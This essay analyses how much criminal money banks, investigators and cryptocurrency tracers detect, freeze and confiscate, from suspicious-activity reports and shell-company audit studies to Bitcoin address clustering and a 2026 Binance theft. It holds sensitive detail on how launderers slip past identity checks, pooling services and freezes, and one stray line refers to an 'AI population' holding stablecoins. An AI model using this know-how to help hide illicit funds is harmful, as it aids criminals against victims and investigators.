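Suppose a bank files 1,000 reports and 100 of them concern real crimes. Its precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 10 per cent. Its recall, the share of crimes it reported, is 50 per cent if it missed another 100 crimes and 1 per cent if it missed another 9,900. The bank's records would be identical in both cases. Europol's 10 per cent counts the reports that someone followed up, whether or not they were correct, so it doesn't measure precision either.

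Payment fraud is easier to measure than money laundering because account owners usually tell the bank when money leaves without their permission. Banks therefore learn about the frauds they failed to stop, so the British finance industry can calculate that it prevented 67 pence of every pound of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2024, according to the Home Office. There is no similar figure for money laundering, because the sender and recipient usually both want the payment to go through.

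Fraud victims' complaints also show how much money the authorities can stop once they know about it. FinCEN runs a programme that quickly alerts its foreign counterparts when an American victim has sent money to online fraudsters. In fiscal year 2025, victims and law enforcement reported 362.6 million dollars to the programme. Its partners froze 182.2 million, or 50 per cent, and returned 95.5 million of that to the victims. These cases are favourable because the amount, the sender and the first receiving account are known, so half is probably close to the most that authorities can expect to freeze of the money they know about, at least outside cryptocurrency.

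### Hidden accounts in leaked bank records

A leak can come close to a random sample of hidden wealth, because the authorities did not choose whose accounts are in it. In 2007 a systems engineer at HSBC's private bank in Switzerland copied the internal records of all 30,412 clients. The engineer gave the records to the French government, which shared them with other countries.

Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) combined these records with Scandinavian tax data in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*. The Scandinavian authorities picked out every account with a possible link to their countries, such as an owner or attorney with a Scandinavian address, and matched about 90 per cent of these accounts to individual taxpayers. The Danish and Norwegian authorities then checked whether the account holders had declared the accounts' income, and found that 90 to 95 per cent had not. The final sample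 for all of Scandinavia was 520 households.

HSBC's clients were probably fairly typical. The bank managed 4.4 per cent of all foreign wealth in Swiss banks, and its clients came from roughly the same mix of countries as other Swiss banks' clients. Alstadsæter and colleagues also cite US Senate investigations that found that 85 to 95 per cent of American-owned accounts at UBS and Credit Suisse were undeclared.

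The bank, however, knew who most of these people were. Anti-money-laundering rules required HSBC to record the beneficial owner of each account, and it appears to have done so even when a shell company held the money. The authorities could match the accounts to tax returns only because these records existed. The bank could therefore attribute close to 100 per cent of the accounts to an owner, although the owners had declared only 5 to 10 per cent of them to the Danish and Norwegian tax authorities. Swiss law at the time did not treat ordinary tax evasion as a crime, so the bank had little reason to report it.

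Even when the authorities had names, they could not always act. A leaked file is generally not enough to prove in court that a hidden account exists. In many cases neither the taxpayer nor the Swiss authorities would cooperate, so the Danish tax authority had to drop the case without taking the money it had noticed.

Alstadsæter and colleagues did the same matching with the Panama Papers, the records of a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies. They could link only 165 households in Norway and Sweden to these companies, partly because many of the companies belonged to other shell companies with unknown owners. They could not calculate a declared share because owning a shell company is legal and the tax investigations were ongoing.

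Tax evasion is an imperfect stand-in for other crime. Most evaders probably earned their money lawfully, so the police had no theft or drug deal to start from and no victim to complain. That makes hidden savings harder to notice than most criminal proceeds. But many evaders felt safe enough to leave money for years at a large bank that knew their names, which would be reckless for a drug trafficker. The records also date from before governments began exchanging bank information automatically, so the undeclared share is probably much lower now. And a leak from a bank contains nothing about criminals who avoid banks.

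### Researchers posing as customers

Researchers can also test the controls by posing as customers and seeing what firms ask for. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this in *Global Shell Games* with firms that set up companies for clients. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, asking about a shell company, which is a company with no real business of its own. They randomly varied how risky the customer appeared.

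International rules require that a company can be traced to its beneficial owner. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the provider required a certified copy of official photo ID, and as partly compliant if an uncertified copy was enough. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results with those of a second round of just over 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. In each round, a little over 60 per cent of the emails received no reply. The table gives the outcomes as shares of the replies.

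| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 25% | 14% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 26% | 23% |
| Asked for no identification | 22% | 26% |
| Refused the customer | 27% | 37% |

Findley and colleagues conclude that compliance did not improve over the decade and may have declined. It is safer to say only that it did not improve. The share of replies that asked for proper identification fell from a quarter to a seventh, but refusals rose by almost the same amount, and a provider that turns away an unknown foreign customer breaks no rule. If refusals count as successes, the success rate was 52 per cent in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. The two groups of providers also differed, because some firms had closed and the second search was more thorough.

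Risky customers did not face much stricter checks. In the first round, providers were less likely to reply to someone who might be financing terrorism, but those who replied asked for identification less often than they did with ordinary customers. Telling providers about the rules or the penalties for breaking them did not increase compliance. Findley and colleagues also found that providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had pressed other countries to adopt the rules.

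Stricter laws were associated with better compliance, but only loosely. Findley and colleagues compared the strictness of countries' laws in 2010 with compliance in the first round, and the laws accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation. Several countries have since introduced public registers of company owners, as ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) notes. At the time of the second round, Britain did not check what people entered in its register, which listed a Mr Jesus Christ with "Heaven" as his country of residence. Britain has since passed legislation requiring identity checks on company directors.

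In the later study of banks, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for them. By October 2021 they had made about 13,000 approaches. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to look more closely at the suspicious companies, but they replied, offered an account and properly identified the owner at nearly the same rates for both kinds. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank staff may be following fixed routines instead of weighing each customer's risk.

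Firms do better in official inspections than in the experiments. British supervisors rated 73 per cent of the firms they reviewed as compliant or generally compliant in the year to March 2024, according to the Home Office. When some supervisors picked 681 medium- and low-risk businesses at random, they found that 142 (21 per cent) were not compliant. The inspections covered many kinds of business in one country, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the experiments. Firms usually know when they are being inspected, whereas the providers in the experiments did not know that their correspondents were researchers.

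The experiments may also overstate how many firms skip identification, because some that offered a company or an account by email might have asked for documents later. A bank can hold a certified passport copy and never suspect its owner, or know very little about a customer and still report a strange payment, so the results are better evidence about whether investigators can link money to a person than about whether anyone notices it. If a quarter of the providers who reply want no identification, investigators who trace money to a company will often find no name behind it.

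### The risk to launderers

Convictions are easier to count than missed payments, and they give some idea of the risk launderers face. England and Wales had 3,756 convictions for money laundering in 2024, including cases where another offence brought the heavier sentence. If 100 billion pounds were laundered a year, that would be one conviction for every 27 million pounds.

Nobody knows how many launderers there are, so this can't be turned into a reliable risk per person. If the average launderer handled 1 million pounds a year, there would be 100,000 of them and about 4 per cent would be convicted each year. At 10 million pounds each the risk would be 38 per cent, and at 100,000 pounds it would be 0.4 per cent. Reuter and Truman's 2004 book on laundering puts the risk in the United States at roughly 5 per cent a year, but that estimate also depends on the unknown number of launderers.

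For a career launderer, a yearly risk of 5 per cent compounds to about 40 per cent over ten years. The money may be much safer than the launderer, because a conviction need not lead investigators to it.

Prices are another clue, since launderers who expect trouble should charge more. Reuter and Truman found that fees for laundering drug money were mostly between a few per cent and about 15 per cent of the amount. If a launderer promises to make good any losses, the fee has to cover the money that the authorities are likely to seize, so a fee of 10 per cent implies that the launderer expects to lose less than that. The fee also has to compensate for the risk of prison, but this may not add much. In England and Wales, the average sentence when laundering was the main offence was 30.6 months in 2024. A 5 per cent yearly risk of such a sentence would average about six weeks in prison for each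 year of business.

The evidence on fees comes largely from criminal cases, so it may not be typical of launderers who were never caught. Low fees are also weak evidence of whether banks notice launderers, who can charge just as little if the police ignore the banks' reports. Even when the police do act, prosecutions often fail. Over the five years to 2024, according to the Home Office, only 53 per cent of prosecutions with laundering as the main offence ended in a conviction, down from a peak of 67 per cent in 2019.

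### Artificial payments with known answers

Researchers can measure how many laundering schemes a monitoring system misses by testing it on synthetic data. They generate artificial customers and payments, hide some schemes among them, and count how many the system finds. Because they know where every scheme is, they can calculate recall as well as precision.

The best-known test of this kind is Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. It compared banks that each monitored their own customers with banks that pooled information within a country or across borders. The banks that pooled information found more of the hidden schemes and raised fewer false alarms. A likely reason is that a scheme that spreads its payments over several banks may not look suspicious to any one of them.

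The comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute detection rates, which fall as the designer hides subtler schemes. Nobody knows which mix of obvious and subtle schemes resembles real laundering, because that would require knowing about the cases banks miss. Real launderers also change their behaviour when banks change their methods.

### How much could they be noticing?

A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough upper limit. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the second catch have marks, the ecologists conclude that they marked about half of all the fish. Here, the reports that banks file on criminals serve as the marks, and the criminals whom investigators find in other ways serve as the second catch.

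The data from FinCEN are detailed enough to try this with the tax authority's criminal cases. Of the cases that the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6 per cent had a main suspect who appeared in some report in the database. In 79.7 per cent of these there was a suspicious activity report, which makes 70.6 per cent of all the cases. About 10.4 per cent of all cases began with such a report, so they have to come out of the calculation:

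(70.6 − 10.4) ÷ (100 − 10.4) = 67 per cent

Firms had therefore filed suspicious activity reports on about two thirds of the suspects whom the IRS found by other means. The FBI's figures are lower, even though they also count links to routine cash reports. The share of its active investigations linked to a report ranges from 15 per cent for international terrorism to 48 per cent for organised drug crime.

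Two thirds is almost certainly too high for criminals in general. The IRS looks for people with large and complicated finances, who are also the people banks are most likely to report. Investigators may prefer suspects who already have a file, and a bank may report a customer only after the police have asked about them. A report on a suspect also doesn't mean the bank noticed all of their money.

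Seizures give a lower limit on how much criminal money the authorities notice. Europol calculated that authorities in the EU froze 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds. If they can freeze at most about half of the money they know about, as in FinCEN's fraud programme, they must know about at least 4 per cent.

The evidence is therefore consistent with a detection rate of between about 4 and 67 per cent. If the courts confiscate about 1 per cent of criminal money, then for every euro they confiscate, somebody notices another 3 to 66 euros that the courts never take. The lower half of the range is more likely, because the main biases in the IRS calculation all push the result upwards. Country A in the earlier example, where banks report 40 per cent of criminal money, is within the range. Country B, where they report 1.6 per cent, is below it, but if the true share of assets frozen is five times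 lower than estimated, the minimum falls to about 0.9 per cent and country B is possible too.

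## How is cryptocurrency traced, and how reliable is the tracing?

Firms that trace cryptocurrency are usually right when they link an address to a criminal service, at least for the few services that researchers have been able to check. But they miss many addresses, including about three quarters of those in one of these checks.

### What a blockchain records

In Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, a payment takes coins from one or more addresses and sends them to others. An address is a string of letters and digits derived from a cryptographic key, and whoever holds the matching secret key can spend the coins at that address. Anyone can download Bitcoin's ledger, which lists the time, amount and addresses of every payment since 2009.

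The Bitcoin ledger contains no names, so an address works like a pen name. Readers can tell that two books share a pen name without knowing who wrote them. A user can create any number of addresses, and the ledger does not show which ones belong together. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) counted about 12 million addresses in April 2013 and estimated that they belonged to at most 6.6 million users, probably far fewer.

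The way Bitcoin handles change helps investigators. Users can't spend only part of what an address received in a payment, so they have to send the whole amount and return the surplus to themselves. Their wallet software usually creates a new address for this change.

### An example with five addresses

Suppose a company pays a ransom of 3 bitcoins to address A. Address B already holds 2 bitcoins from somewhere else, and D has received payments before, but C is new to the ledger. These payments follow, ignoring fees:

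| Payment | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | A: 3 |
| 2 | A: 3 and B: 2 | D: 4 and C: 1 |
| 3 | D: 4 and E: 6 | E: 10 |

The investigator starts by grouping addresses. Payment 2 required the secret keys of both A and B, so the same person probably controls both. This inference is called the multi-input rule. C is probably the change address, because it is new and D is not, so the investigator groups C with A and B. Payment 3 puts D and E in a second group by the multi-input rule.

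The investigator then labels the addresses with their owners. The investigator once opened an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, which gave E as the address for deposits. E therefore belongs to the exchange, and so does D.

The investigator can now estimate how much of the ransom reached the exchange. Four of the 5 bitcoins in payment 2 went there, but only 3 of the 5 came from the ransom. At least 2 bitcoins of ransom must have reached the exchange, because only 1 bitcoin went elsewhere. If the investigator assumes that the coins mixed evenly, the estimate is 2.4 bitcoins. *ABF-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that trace cryptocurrency, notes that all such divisions of mixed money depend on an assumption like this.

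The last step takes place off the ledger. The police ask the exchange which customer's account it credited with the 4 bitcoins, and the exchange looks up the name it recorded when it checked that customer's identity.

Any of these steps can go wrong. A and B might belong to two people who made a joint payment, or D might be the change address and C the seller's. The exchange's customer might be a front for the extortionist, or a trader who bought the coins honestly. Without customer identification, investigators would have a labelled group of addresses but could not link it to a person.

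### Testing the grouping rules

Meiklejohn and colleagues grouped addresses by combining the existing multi-input rule with a new rule for change addresses. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, from which they labelled 1,070 addresses by hand. Grouping extended these labels to more than 1.8 million addresses.

The researchers tested their change rule against later transactions. A change address should never receive another payment, so they counted an error whenever an address labelled as change did. The error rate was 13 per cent at first, but most of the apparent errors came from gambling sites that paid winnings back to the same address. Ignoring these cut the rate to 1 per cent, and waiting a week before labelling an address cut it to 0.17 per cent.

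Even then, the rule produced a false group of 1.6 million addresses that included both Mt. Gox, a large exchange, and Silk Road, a drug market. A single wrong link merges two whole groups, so a few errors can make the result useless. Meiklejohn and colleagues had to exclude more payment patterns and remove some errors by hand.

Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, tested such rules on far more data. They found 35 million payments where the owner had later revealed the change address by spending from it together with an earlier address. They trained a machine-learning model on most of these payments and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.06 per cent, the model found 82 per cent of the change addresses, compared with 39 per cent for a vote among simple rules.

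When Möser and Narayanan applied the model to the rest of the ledger without safeguards, 113 of 273 known services ended up in one giant group. After they stopped the program from merging groups that appeared to be paying each other, it merged two known services in only seven cases. The improved grouping also raised the measured flow of bitcoins from darknet markets to exchanges by 14 per cent. But they used the multi-input rule to decide which answers were correct, so their test could not detect that rule's mistakes.

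*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tests the multi-input rule against real ownership records, which were available because European law had required cryptocurrency firms to report their addresses. Among the reported addresses, the rule never grouped addresses from different firms, and it linked 71 per cent of the pairs that belonged to the same firm.

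However, this result depended heavily on one large firm and excluded all the unlisted addresses that the rule had added to the groups. With these included, precision fell to 36 per cent and recall to 44 per cent, and for some firms the rule failed almost completely. If the firms left some of their own addresses off the lists, the true precision is higher, but the low recall is harder to explain this way.

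*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) attributes the rule's success largely to users' habits, such as reusing addresses and combining them unnecessarily. The rule therefore probably works well for some users and badly for others, as Müller and colleagues found.

### How good are the commercial labels?

Police forces and banks mostly buy their labels from tracing firms, which add their own evidence to the grouping rules. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the labels of Chainalysis, the market leader, with records that police had seized from three criminal services. Chainalysis had identified 25 per cent of the addresses of BestMixer, a service that pooled customers' coins to hide their origin. For the drug markets Hansa and Wall Street Market, it had identified 79 per cent and 95 per cent. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of its labels were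 false positives.

One objection, in an article reposted by the exchange MEXC, is that these were well-known services, so Chainalysis may have had data on them when it built its methods. The objection is fair, and it makes the 25 per cent for BestMixer look worse. For a criminal service that no firm has heard of, the share is zero. Lubbertsen and colleagues also used a second firm's labels and concluded that findings about one firm are hard to generalise to another.

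Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For *Showing the Receipts* (2024), researchers searched for addresses that had received ransoms, then checked the ones they found against the labels of a tracing firm whose data they had not used. The firm had labelled 51 per cent of them as ransomware. The researchers may have misidentified some of the others, and there is no complete list of ransom payments to check them against.

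The reliability of the labels was disputed in the case against Roman Sterlingov, whom American prosecutors charged with running Bitcoin Fog, another pooling service. The prosecutors relied partly on Chainalysis' software, Reactor. According to Atlas21, Chainalysis' head of investigations testified that she was "unaware" of scientific evidence of the software's accuracy. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence called Reactor "junk science" and that an expert from the rival firm CipherTrace described its attributions as "unverifiable". Chainalysis defended the software but resisted requests for its source code, according to Accounting Today.

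Money Laundering News (2024) explains that, under American rules, a judge considers whether experts have tested and published a method, whether it has a known error rate and whether the field accepts it. Judge Randolph Moss held hearings on these points and admitted the evidence, partly on the grounds that anyone with enough time could check a particular group against the public ledger with pencil and paper. A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable.

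The defence had a point about the error rate, because checking a group by hand can show that the software applied its rules correctly but not that the rules identify the right owner. Lubbertsen and colleagues published their test more than a year after the verdict. The court had to decide whether the tracing evidence was good enough to put before a jury, a much narrower question than how much criminal money tracing finds. Müller and colleagues warn judges that the reliability of grouping varies by service, and that this matters for seizures and early suspicions as well as for trials.

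### Where the trail gets harder to follow

Services that pool funds make tracing harder because the ledger shows the deposits and withdrawals but not which deposit funded which withdrawal. An ordinary exchange has the same effect, although it normally keeps records that the police can request. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) stresses that the grouping rules are only probabilistic, even for ordinary payments.

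Criminals can also move funds from one blockchain to another, and the investigator then has to match a payment on the first ledger with one on the second. *LOCARD* (2026) presents an AI system for this kind of tracing and includes data on the money stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The data labels addresses up to three steps from the starting points, and the paper describes mapping the complete laundering network as an open challenge. Privacy coins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hide the sender, the recipient or the amount, remove some of the information needed for tracing.

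Most published accuracy tests concern Bitcoin, but much illicit money now moves in stablecoins. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates that stablecoins made up nearly 95 per cent of the money reaching sanctioned organisations and countries in 2025. Most stablecoins run on ledgers where an address has a running balance, like a bank account, so there is no change address to find. The Bitcoin error rates don't show whether this makes stablecoins easier or harder to trace.

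TRM Labs, which, like Chainalysis, sells tracing services, also found that sanctioned organisations and countries had changed which services they use. Their flows to and from centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while their flows involving decentralised services and services with weak or no customer identification more than tripled.

### What machine learning adds

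Some recent research tries to fix the rules for grouping addresses. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from payment patterns and flags merges that look suspicious. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) groups addresses more strictly, linking them only if they derive from the same public key. This method cannot merge two different keys by mistake, but it fails to link an owner's addresses if each uses a new key.

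Other models are designed to detect laundering directly. They usually learn from addresses that someone has already labelled, so they are best at finding the kinds of laundering investigators already recognise. In 2024 the tracing firm Elliptic, working with researchers from MIT and IBM, gave an exchange 52 suspected laundering patterns that ended in deposits there. The exchange had already linked 14 of them to customers it suspected of laundering. It had flagged fewer than one customer in 10,000, so 14 matches is far more than chance would produce. Nobody established whether the other 38 were false alarms or laundering the exchange had missed.

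AI agents can also carry out whole investigations. *AMLBench* (2026), which tests them on real laundering incidents, argues that a useful test must cover an entire investigation, because success at single predictions is weak evidence of success at the whole task. ABF-Bench gives an agent some starting addresses and limited access to the ledger, then scores both the path it finds and the records it collects as evidence. Agents that do well on such tests could clear investigators' backlog of cases. But the agents start with a lead, so the tests don't measure how much illicit money nobody has noticed.

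### How much illicit money do the tracers recognise?

Each year the tracing firms add up the money that reached addresses they have linked to crime or sanctions. For 2025, Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, and TRM Labs counted $158 billion.

The totals are similar partly by coincidence. Sanctioned organisations and countries account for about 104 billion of Chainalysis' total, according to AMBCrypto's *Sanctioned entities moved $104B through crypto in 2025*, and for 93 billion of TRM Labs'. Everything else comes to 50 billion in Chainalysis' count and 65 billion in TRM Labs', a difference of 30 per cent. One stablecoin pegged to the Russian rouble accounts for 72 billion of TRM Labs' 93 billion, and TRM Labs accepts that not all of this was sanctions evasion.

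The firms differ even more on Chinese-language laundering networks. Chainalysis estimates that these handled 16.1 billion dollars in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), while TRM Labs estimates over 103 billion. TRM Labs includes escrow services and underground banks, so the categories are probably different. Its estimate and its sanctions figure also add up to 196 billion, more than its total of 158 billion, so either the two overlap or part of the estimate falls outside the total.

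Both firms call their totals minimums and expect to raise them. TRM Labs leaves out unattributed addresses, the later laundering of money it has already counted, and crimes whose proceeds began as ordinary currency. Its total would normally exclude a drug dealer's cash sales, even if the dealer later bought cryptocurrency with the money. The table compares some first estimates with later ones.

| Firm and year of activity | First estimate | Later estimate | First as share of later |
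|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2023 | $24.2bn | $46.1bn | 52% |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | $40.9bn | $57.2bn | 72% |
| TRM Labs, 2023 | $34.8bn | $73.3bn | 47% |

Chainalysis revised its 2023 estimate within a year. TRM Labs first raised its own estimate for that year to over 58 billion dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*, and has since raised it again. Revisions of this size can make a trend disappear. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis reported a fall in illicit volume in 2024 but warned that better attribution would probably turn it into a rise, and it did.

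The increase of 21.9 billion for 2023 combines newly discovered addresses with a broader definition of what to count, so not all of it is crime that Chainalysis had overlooked. Chainalysis attributed much of the increase to organisations that provide services to criminals, such as vendors on the Cambodian marketplace Huione. It had also begun to include some addresses that its software had flagged only as suspected of crime, whereas it had required documentary support for earlier totals. The two totals don't show how much of the increase came from new addresses and how much from the broader definition.

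Still, the revisions suggest that a firm's first count includes perhaps half to three quarters of the illicit money it recognises a year or two later. The first count must include a smaller share of all illicit money, because some addresses never get a label. But the ledger is permanent, so once investigators identify an address they can look back at every payment it ever received, while bank investigators rarely have such a complete record to return to.

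Victims' complaints provide a rough check on the tracing firms' totals for scams. For 2024, the FBI recorded 9.3 billion dollars of losses involving cryptocurrency, slightly below the 10 or 11 billion that Chainalysis and TRM Labs had counted. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) puts the FBI's number 67 per cent above Chainalysis' and 55 per cent above TRM Labs', but it uses the FBI's total for all internet crime, 16.6 billion.

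Marrinan also cites research suggesting that 85 per cent of fraud victims never report the crime. If reported losses are 15 per cent of the total, the total was about 62 billion dollars, and the tracing firms had recognised about a sixth of it. Unreported losses are probably smaller on average, which would raise that share. However, most people who complain to the FBI are American, while the firms count victims everywhere, which would lower it.

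### Under 1 per cent, or nearly half?

Chainalysis says that illicit transactions are less than 1 per cent of cryptocurrency activity, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. This figure counts only the activity that the firm knows to be illicit, so it could be low because there is little crime or because the firm misses most of it. The percentage also depends on what the illicit activity is compared with. TRM Labs' illicit total of 158 billion dollars is 1.2 per cent of the volume it can attribute to known services and similar addresses, but 2.7 per cent of the money leaving exchanges and similar firms.

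The economists Sean Foley, Jonathan Karlsen and Tālis Putniņš reached a very different result in a 2019 article, estimating that illegal activity accounted for 46 per cent of bitcoin transactions up to April 2017, or about 76 billion dollars a year. They started with users they could link to police seizures or darknet markets, then looked for others using two methods, one based on who traded with whom and the other on how known illegal users' behaviour differed from everyone else's.

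Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar replied in a 2021 working paper that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 per cent of bitcoin volume. They had first removed the large majority of payments on the ledger, which they considered economically meaningless, so those payments did not inflate the total and make the share look small. But they counted only known entities, so they too could have missed a lot of crime.

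The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Foley and colleagues' 46 per cent is a share of the number of transactions, and their estimate by value was lower, at 23 per cent, because drug buyers make many small transactions. They also studied Bitcoin's early years and found that the illegal share fell as the currency became more popular, whereas Makarov and Schoar's figure is for the end of 2020. Foley and colleagues' estimate may also be too high, because lawful users who value privacy can behave like illegal ones. Their estimate is poor evidence about cryptocurrency today, but it shows how much the result can change when researchers try to estimate crime that nobody has labelled.

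The firms that publish the annual totals have conflicting commercial interests. They sell tracing to police forces, which might buy more if crime looks serious, and to exchanges, which would like their industry to look clean. Transparency International U.S. (2026) recommends treating the totals as "directional rather than definitive". Exchanges also use tracing data selectively. Binance claimed in November 2025 that illicit activity on its platform had fallen sharply, but Chainalysis later said the exchange had left key crime data out of its figures, according to ICIJ.

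## How much illicit cryptocurrency is frozen or recovered?

In the largest recent thefts, companies and authorities froze about 4 to 45 per cent of the money, depending mainly on which coins the thieves took. For illicit cryptocurrency as a whole, the share is probably closer to 1 per cent. Police have sometimes recovered nearly all of a stolen fortune, but those famous cases are unusual.

### The Binance theft

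On the evening of 29 October 2026, hackers emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, most of them in about 20 minutes. Within a day, the tracing firm TRM Labs attributed the theft "with high confidence" to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit (Associated Press, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*, 2026). The FBI and the Secret Service agreed that weekend (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea denies involvement.

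Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the first freezes came within an hour of the first transfer. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main sweep. Three minutes later, Circle froze $823 million of its own stablecoin, USDC, bringing the total to about $1.8 billion. By 12:30 a.m. London time, the total had reached $2.7 billion.

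The frozen total has hardly changed since. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance put it at about $3 billion the next day and at $2.85 billion on 3 November. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report, still gave $2.85 billion on 27 November. Nearly all of the freezing therefore happened on the first night, and four weeks of tracing by police and private firms added at most a few hundred million dollars.

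### How issuers freeze tokens

A stablecoin runs on a blockchain program that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer has a key that lets it add an address to a blocklist, and the program then rejects any payment from that address. The tokens stay at the address, where anyone can see them, but nobody can spend them. The issuer doesn't need to know who controls an address to block it, so having no owner would not protect an AI population's stablecoins.

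Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to an address that the government controls, which turns a freeze into a seizure. The U.S. Secret Service's *Verified Complaint* (2025) describes how investigators traced money from more than 430 suspected fraud victims through a network of accounts. They froze and seized about $225 million in USDT, and the government then asked a court to confiscate it.

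Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer. Thousands of computers check each payment against the same rules, and none of them can block an address alone. To stop a thief, the people who run most of these computers would have to install new software. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to reverse a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Some people in the industry proposed doing it again after the 2025 theft from Bybit, but leading Ethereum developers rejected the idea. An exchange can still freeze bitcoin or ether that a thief deposits there, because it then holds the keys needed to move the coins.

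In the Binance case, the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether after the first freezes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). Ripple could freeze $40.5 million of its stablecoin but not $296 million of stolen XRP, a coin closely associated with the company, because XRP has no freeze control. The one exception among coins without an issuer was on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, where a committee with emergency powers moved about $30 million of ether and Arbitrum's own token out of the hackers' wallet.

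Speed also mattered. Tether froze about $1.77 billion of USDT in all, but by Novaknown's account the hackers also sold about $325 million of it and moved another $360 million into lending services. If those amounts make up the rest of the stolen USDT, then Tether's share was:

1.77 ÷ (1.77 + 0.325 + 0.36) = 72 per cent

Ripple acted an hour after Tether's first freeze. By then the hackers had sold $48 million of Ripple's stablecoin, so the company stopped only 46 per cent.

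The hackers accepted poor prices to get rid of tokens that an issuer could freeze. They traded the $325 million of USDT for ether that Chainalysis valued at $285 million, a loss of 12 per cent. That loss is near the top of the range of fees Reuter and Truman found for laundering drug money. Across all their trades, the hackers lost about $119 million, or 3 per cent of the money that escaped the freezes.

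### Traced, frozen and seized shares

Four weeks after the theft, the shares of the stolen money that had been traced, frozen and seized differed widely. The table uses Binance's estimate that $6.34 billion was stolen.

| Stage, late November 2026 | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Traced (estimate) | $5.4–6.0bn | 85–95% |
| Frozen | $2.85bn | 45% |
| Covered by authority to seize or restrain | $1.2bn | 19% |
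| Confiscated | none | 0% |

The traced share is the least certain figure. On the first night, the tracing firms could trace nearly all the money. Elliptic estimates that launderers have since put $342 million through a coinjoin service, which combines many people's coins in one payment to hide their origin. If investigators lost track of all of that and nothing else, they could still follow about 95 per cent of the stolen money.

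More than $600 million also passed through THORChain, a decentralised exchange that does not identify its customers, although some of this money may have passed through twice. Investigators can often match payments into such a service with payments out of it. If they lost track of this money too, the traced share would be about 85 per cent.

According to Greig, Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets in the first few days, with money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought ordinary automation under human supervision was a more likely explanation than an AI agent. The speed made the funds hard to freeze, but Elliptic could still count the wallets.

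Investigators may know which organisation stole the money without knowing who controls it now. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers in exchange for a lump sum or a percentage.

Tracing money to a known business doesn't necessarily stop it either. Reporters working with ICIJ followed tens of thousands of cryptocurrency transactions and found that criminals had opened accounts at some of the biggest exchanges or sent money to accounts there.

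Court action came after the freeze and covered less money. The Associated Press reported on 12 November that the American government had authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Eleven days later, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), the government asked a court to confiscate more than $1.1 billion, about two fifths of the frozen money.

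Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) objects that the government's recovery figure of $2.9 billion combines frozen, seized and returned assets. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance replaced all of the stolen assets. This adds to the confusion because Binance bore the loss itself, so its customers lost nothing even though more than half of the stolen money is still out of reach.

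Even the frozen share depends slightly on the date used to value the coins. TRM Labs valued the stolen coins at $6.36 billion when the hackers took them and at $6.23 billion a day later, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Frozen stablecoins keep their dollar value, so when bitcoin and ether prices fall, the frozen share rises even if no more coins are frozen.

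### What happened to the Bybit money

In February 2025 TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, almost all in ether. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published several updates on where the money was.

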